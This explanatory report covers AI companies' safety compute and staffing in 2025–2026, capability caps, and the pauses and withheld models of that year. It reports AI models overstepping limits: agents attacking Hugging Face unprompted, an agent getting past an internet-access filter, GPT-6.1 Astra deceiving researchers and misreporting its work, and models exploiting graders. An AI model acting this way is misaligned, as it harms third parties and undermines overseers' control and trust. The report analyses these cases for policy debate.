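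OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to training it). In August 2026, the monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by Astra. OpenAI doesn't intend to bill customers for the cost, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

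The three percentages are shares of different totals. For example, a hypothetical company might have 1,000 units of compute and use 600 for research and 400 to serve customers. Its monitoring covers 100 units of inference. This example assumes that Chen's percentage refers to research compute.

| Percentage | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety uses 6% of research compute | 6% × 600 | 36 units |
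| The company shifts 5–10% of research compute to safety | 5–10% × 600 | 30–60 units, added to what safety already had |
| Monitoring adds 20% to the inference it covers | 20% × 100 | 20 units |

At this company, the largest percentage represents the smallest amount of compute. If Chen meant all compute instead of research compute, the shift would be 50–100 units.

### The pledge of 2023

OpenAI promised much more in 2023, when it said it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team responsible.

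The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders stepped down in 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it without ever giving it the resources it had promised, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of compute would have fallen quickly, because the promise covered only compute the company had already secured. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its computing capacity grew at the same rate, the promised amount would have fallen from 20% of the total to just under 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

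The pledge also had little to do with suppressing dangerous capabilities, because the team's task was to control future systems. The company could have used the entire 20% for that task without blocking any questions about nerve agents.

### Counting people and publications

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, gives a rough estimate of how many people at leading AI companies focus on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or about 3.4%.

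About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The xAI number matches the Washington Post's report on Grok's safety team.

Mentat objects that the count doesn't define safety work. An engineer who spends half the week on a classifier or a lawyer who vets applicants for trusted access might not count as full-time safety staff. The staff total also includes salespeople, recruiters and, at Google DeepMind, scientists who don't work on chatbots. Safety's share of the technical staff on leading models could therefore be well above 3.4%. Olson also made the estimate before Anthropic expanded its safeguards team ahead of the Fable 5 launch and before staff moved to safety work in the autumn.

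Publications are easier to count than staff. In one tally, Google's Gemini sorted 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title into safety, capabilities and other topics. The newest were from 2025. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic.

The result for Anthropic is less reliable than it looks, because the tally missed many safety posts that appear only on the company's separate alignment site. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. Companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but they lose little by publishing safety research. A company could therefore publish mostly safety papers while most of its researchers work on capabilities.

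### What 6% is worth in money

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures rely on press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025, so Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the companies' IPO documents.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Inference | Staff and other costs |
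|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

Research compute was the largest single expense at Anthropic and Z.ai, and probably at MiniMax too. The breakdown has no separate category for safety.

**Illustration: a year of safety compute at 6%.** Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If safety work had used 6% of it all year, the bill would have been:

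6% × $4.1 billion = $246 million

That equals 3.6% of Anthropic's spending on all compute, including inference, and 2.5% of its total expenses. The calculation applies data from one week of 2026 to all of 2025 and assumes that safety researchers' compute cost as much per unit as everyone else's. It also leaves out safety researchers' salaries.

So the same $246 million could be reported as 6%, 3.6% or 2.5%. The sum would also be much larger now. Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If safety's share stays constant, the safety budget, the capability budget and the dollar gap between them all grow at the same rate.

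*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public to calculate that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending. The rest went to research, model development and other uses. Anthropic had filed the prospectus with the US financial regulator by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

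In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. It could therefore presumably move far more compute to safety, although it says demand has usually exceeded its supply.

### No separate budget for suppression

None of these accounts shows how much a company spends on keeping dangerous capabilities from users. Companies probably pay for some of that work from product budgets, and much of what they call safety has another purpose. The table lists plausible ways a company might record spending on each kind of work.

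| Work | Does it suppress a capability? | Where a company might book it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and safe-completion training | Yes | Product development or general post-training |
| Filtering dangerous text out of training data | Yes | Data preparation |
| Designing classifiers | Yes | Safety |
| Running classifiers on customers' requests | Yes | Cost of serving customers |
| Vetting applicants for trusted access | Yes | Sales, legal or security |
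| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, but it shows what to suppress | Safety |
| Interpretability and alignment research | Mostly no | Safety |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | Mostly no | Safety or security |

The compute spent on refusal training is especially hard to count separately. In OpenAI's safe-completion method, the same training step makes the model both more useful and safer, so its compute can't be divided between the two goals.

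Anthropic's 6% figure probably leaves out some work on suppression and includes alignment research that has nothing to do with users' dangerous questions, so we can't tell from published figures whether suppression gets more than 6% or much less.

### Cheap safeguards and research with two uses

Even an exact figure for safety's share of staff and compute would be a poor measure of how well a company suppresses dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic made its weapons safeguard cheaper, apparently without weakening it, but the change would have appeared as a cut in safety spending.

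Safety research can also be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project from April 2026 in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week. The $246 million in the illustration would pay for more than 13,000 such projects, so a lack of good ideas or of people to check the results may limit safety research more than a lack of chips.

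However, a small budget isn't evidence of good engineering, because a company that neglects safeguards also spends little on them. Outsiders need tests of the safeguards themselves, like FAR.AI's, to tell the two cases apart.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. OpenAI's work after the Hugging Face attack included training models not to exploit weaknesses in the programs that grade them. A model that can fool its grader may learn to fake a result. Once it can't fool the grader, it has to learn the task, which makes it both safer and a better product. Claude's April project is another example, because a model that can run safety experiments by itself can probably run capability experiments too.

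A company under pressure to report a higher share for safety could therefore easily do so by relabelling such projects as safety work, without changing what anyone does. Anthropic's rule of counting work balanced evenly between safety and capabilities as capability research partly prevents this.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If that target were applied to compute alone, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold from its July level.

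A minimum share for safety requires trustworthy accounts of how companies use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and that an independent auditor verify them. Their format lists safeguard classifiers separately, so readers could see one part of suppression that isn't visible in today's figures. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 4% of its compute for safeguard classifiers, 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities and 64% for research that does. After a reallocation, the first two shares each rise to 11% and capability research falls to 19%.

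Larsen and Dean prefer capping capability work to setting a minimum for safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to put stronger rules in place.

A cap on capability work removes the temptation to relabel projects only if the definition of that work is strict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies rename projects to escape it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then companies could not use the compute freed by the cap for safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases,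 would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss actual capability research. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That makes sense if the aim is to slow AI development, but a register built this way could omit some of the most efficient safeguards.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes conditional incentives rather than a permanent share of resources for safety. If governments need to slow AI development, they would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed that threshold, and not before, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the recommendations, worry that badly designed regulation could do more harm than good, and aren't certain that slowing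 down is worth it.

### Who would give up the compute

Any increase in safety's share of compute has to come from capability research or from customers. Gan compares these two options in a mathematical model of one company over 18 months, starting when AI can automate programming and ending when AI outperforms the top human experts. At first, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

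Most of the important numbers are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company changes nothing, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He doesn't present the 75% as an estimate, and he also tries 25%. The 5% for safety is also an assumption, though it is close to Anthropic's 6%.

In the model, safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces all later danger. A month of research at the 5% share cuts the danger from then on by about 8%. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, s:

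speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

| Safety's share of all compute | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 20% | 1.50 |
| One-third | 1.79 |

Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The case for a large minimum share depends heavily on this relationship, but nobody has measured whether it holds for real safety research.

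If the compute for safety comes from serving customers, capability research keeps its pace, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, each new level of ability arrives later. That gives safety researchers more time to prepare, but the company also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. Growing compute shortens the delay, so halving capability research's share postpones the end of the 18 months by only about four months.

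Gan then limits how much service customers may lose to 11.5% of what they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth. This limit allows a constant safety share of nearly 15% without cutting capability research. If the company spends more of the extra compute early, when the resulting knowledge can protect against more of the later danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Letting the company cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

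Whether compute for safety should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens to the capability researchers' chips once their work is finished. If those chips can serve customers immediately, each month of delay in that research keeps a large increase in compute from customers, so they lose less if the compute is taken from them now. If the chips can't serve customers immediately, customers lose little from a delay, and capability research should contribute compute too. The break-even point is where customers would receive 63.5% of all compute at the end.

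That conclusion depends on the starting shares. If capability research already uses more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of extra safety compute, even when customers could use every chip it frees. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. That figure includes safety research and internal use as well as capability research, so capability research's own share could be below 64%. If its share is above 64%, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

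The model gives some support to setting a share in advance. A regulator who commits to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who knows, as long as safety research doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the regulator can more easily choose the wrong share, because the rule may speed up the development it was meant to make safer.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that the regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its chips, and that a deadline can represent competition from rival companies. Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI, so a company could triple its safety research as Gan suggests without adding any protection against users who want help with a weapon.

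## The delayed and withheld models of 2026

Outsiders can often see when a company cancels a launch or postpones a training run, but not how it divides its chips between safety and capabilities. Either step can reduce the company's lead over competitors and the sales that come from that lead. OpenAI and Anthropic took several such steps in the second half of 2026. The lost time is easier to measure than the lost revenue, because customers who can't get a new model usually keep paying for the old one.

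### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced refusals of cyber requests to measure their full ability.

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the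 company doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, days before it classed Astra as Critical and began releasing it.

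The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says OpenAI stopped this run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

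OpenAI had announced this pause by 25 September. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had "only recently" resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg calls the pause brief, but it could have lasted up to seven and a half weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization"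 or at telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also reached the Critical cyber level. It cost half as much per token as its predecessor and was available on most of ChatGPT's paid plans. OpenAI said that Terra kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra and was more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of a task. Since OpenAI was willing to sell another model with Critical hacking ability, the danger of misuse probably wasn't why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

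### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic had also slowed some of its work over the summer. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would start pretraining its next leading model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay doesn't affect models already on sale (Rojas,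 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the other steps. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues it had found in its own systems.

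Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Researchers working on safety, alignment and security can use the model as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

The staff move looks large compared with Parmy Olson's estimate in March, which implied that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170 full-time safety staff. But it may not be permanent, since Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

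### Models that act on their own

Most of the delays in 2026 addressed what models do without being asked, whereas most safeguards that suppress a capability deal with people who ask a model for something dangerous.

| Date | Step | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic keeps Mythos from general release | Misuse by users |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and holds back its largest run | Agents' behaviour and the model's hacking ability |
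| August | Anthropic stops outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training environments | Agents' behaviour |
| September | OpenAI pauses training, testing and use that involve tools | Agents' behaviour |
| September | OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions |
| November | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay | Theft of the weights, and alignment |

GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's tests because it exceeded its instructions on ordinary tasks, and refusing every question about nerve agents would not have changed that result. The Hugging Face incident also shows why refusals are unsuited to this problem. With its usual refusals, a model might have declined to hack anything, but then OpenAI couldn't have measured its hacking ability. Testing that ability safely requires a secure environment and a model that attacks only its assigned targets.

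Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's work on security helps suppress dangerous capabilities, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers. Some of the staff Anthropic is moving will also work on safeguards against misuse, but it hasn't said how many. The delays are therefore better evidence that companies will give up time for safety in general than that they will do so to withhold dangerous help from users.

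### The size of a six-week delay

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14–15 points a year. If Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks, it would lose:

6 ÷ 52 × 14 = 1.6 points

6 ÷ 52 × 15 = 1.7 points

That is about a tenth of the 17-point rise in the leading score between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is also an upper estimate, because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving existing models, and can apply what they learn to the large run when it starts in January.

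However, the evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic's index score also started rising twice as fast, six weeks without progress would leave it up to 3.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

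The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan borrowed for his model, has tried to account for the research that continues. Its estimates, which are medians with wide uncertainty, appear in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
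| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. Even so, the 14-day wait has a much larger effect in his model if Anthropic keeps it up. The postponement happens once, but the wait would recur with each new model and slow the process by which each model helps build the next.

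The wait would affect companies differently, depending on why their progress has sped up. METR attributes around 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's own use of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If both are right, the wait would slow OpenAI less than Anthropic.

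Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, releasing its next model six weeks late would halve that lead. Lifland could still be right about the effect on research, because customers might get the next Claude six weeks late while Anthropic's progress towards more dangerous models slipped by only a few days.

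The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic lost no immediate sales by delaying pretraining, because the model wouldn't have earned anything for months. It can shift chips from research to customers, so it could presumably also have sold some of the computing power freed by the delay. OpenAI probably lost more immediate sales by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release.

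### Whether slowing down is enough

In September, Amodei argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because of the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6–12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

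Amodei thinks earlier calls to pause, such as those in 2023, made little sense. Models at the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

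Six weeks is about 6–12% of the time he wants. He hopes to gain more time through legislation that would let the government block models whose abilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He opposes a complete stop because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, doubts that companies can safely keep making models more powerful. He says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. His colleague Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China allows. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible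 and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the US resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

This plan partly addresses Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but failed negotiations could use up much of US companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6–12 months. Lifland accepts this risk because he doesn't believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent model.

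The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard alignment is. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI safely, and suggested open models as one way. But neither he nor Amodei has shown that scaling AI safely is possible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't.

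Amodei also argues that a careful company improves the whole industry. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is some support for his argument, since OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees soon after Anthropic made the same promise in September. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's competition also pushes other companies to build more powerful models. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

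### Pachocki's common limit

Pachocki worries that companies will learn to build stronger models faster than they learn to monitor them. In September he called for voluntary slowdowns until developers agreed on safety standards. On 22 November he proposed a limit that all developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model than reading its chain of thought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

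The limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means better predictions.

On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at around 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and doesn't claim that range is the limit. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, and a model in the new range would give it about 50%.

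Companies are hard to compare on this measure because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its scores lower. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first scores 0.91 and the second scores 0.70, so the second seems far more advanced. Testers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters instead.

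A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress between them, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures. OpenAI gave competitors useful information about its pretraining by publishing the figures, but so far no company has agreed to a limit.

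### Marketing, or a barrier to rivals

Some critics think these warnings and delays mainly serve the companies that announce them. Tech Trenches, which publishes technology commentary, points out that Anthropic's announcement came eleven days after its shares began trading. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so the products it was selling that quarter arrived on time. The Next Web describes a similar sequence in June, when Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown and released Fable 5 within nine days.

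The timing is weak evidence. Between 1 September and 30 November, Anthropic released models on three dates, filed its public prospectus and listed its shares. Every day in that period was within 17 days of one of these events, so almost any announcement would have looked well timed. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the dates. It also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

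Its stronger complaint is that nobody can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November schedule, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin. The same problem applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could check this, but nobody has said they will.

Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, saying that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. This is one good reason to believe that the delay is real, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that the delay is only one of several costly steps, which also include moving researchers away from capability work.

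Critics also suspect the companies of using regulation to keep competitors out. The rules Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its listing, could easily afford the testing and the waiting periods, while a smaller company trying to catch up would face the same costs with much less money.

Amodei answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). A 60–90-day wait would fit that description, because the companies with the best models would lose the most from not using them in research. A challenger could catch up while those companies waited, though it would have to wait too if it reached the frontier.

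But Anthropic has also proposed weaker rules. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's language on state laws. Until it does, the bill is better evidence than the essay of what the company has asked lawmakers to pass.

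### Zuckerberg's objection

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can judge when its own model is ready, and a common schedule would hold back careful companies along with careless ones.

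OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra supports him, since the company acted without an agreement with its competitors. Amodei replies that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that ignores safety standards could put the public at risk even if all the others followed them. A company that delays a model alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to release it sooner.

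### Withholding what would hurt the company

A more cynical argument is that companies hold back only what would damage their own business. Business customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or opens apps without permission, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a bad product even if it had posed no danger to the public. An agent that breaks into another company can bring lawsuits and investigations against its developer. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

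This explains much of what happened in 2026, including why the companies responded so quickly to agents that broke the rules. It is a weaker explanation for two of Anthropic's decisions, since the company could have sold more without them. Amodei says Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. It then launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, although that angered paying customers.

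A cynic can answer that a biological attack with Claude's help would ruin Anthropic, or that the company's reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. Both may be true, but if any sacrifice counts as good business in the long run, no decision could ever disprove the cynical view. A narrower claim, that companies give up a safety measure when a competitor gets close, is easier to test.

### Promises under pressure

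Anthropic has already weakened one promise for that reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

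One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one will soon have the best model, and the public may be no safer. But the new policy is weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company has the strongest motive to cut corners. The change removed a promise that would have required Anthropic to stop in some circumstances, though the company can still slow down voluntarily, as it did in November.

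OpenAI made a broader promise on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. They didn't give a threshold, a deadline or a way to enforce the commitment.

Stock market listings may make such promises harder to keep. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and were under pressure to justify those valuations with a steady supply of better models. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion over five years on expanding AI, which they will need to earn back. Anthropic went public in November. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, but by mid-November it was raising money at a valuation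 of $1.25 trillion, so it already has investors who expect rapid growth.

A company that lists its shares must also tell investors how its caution might hurt its business. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and "slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Shareholders who bought after reading that have less reason to complain about a six-week delay, but they may be less patient if a longer one lets a competitor overtake Claude.
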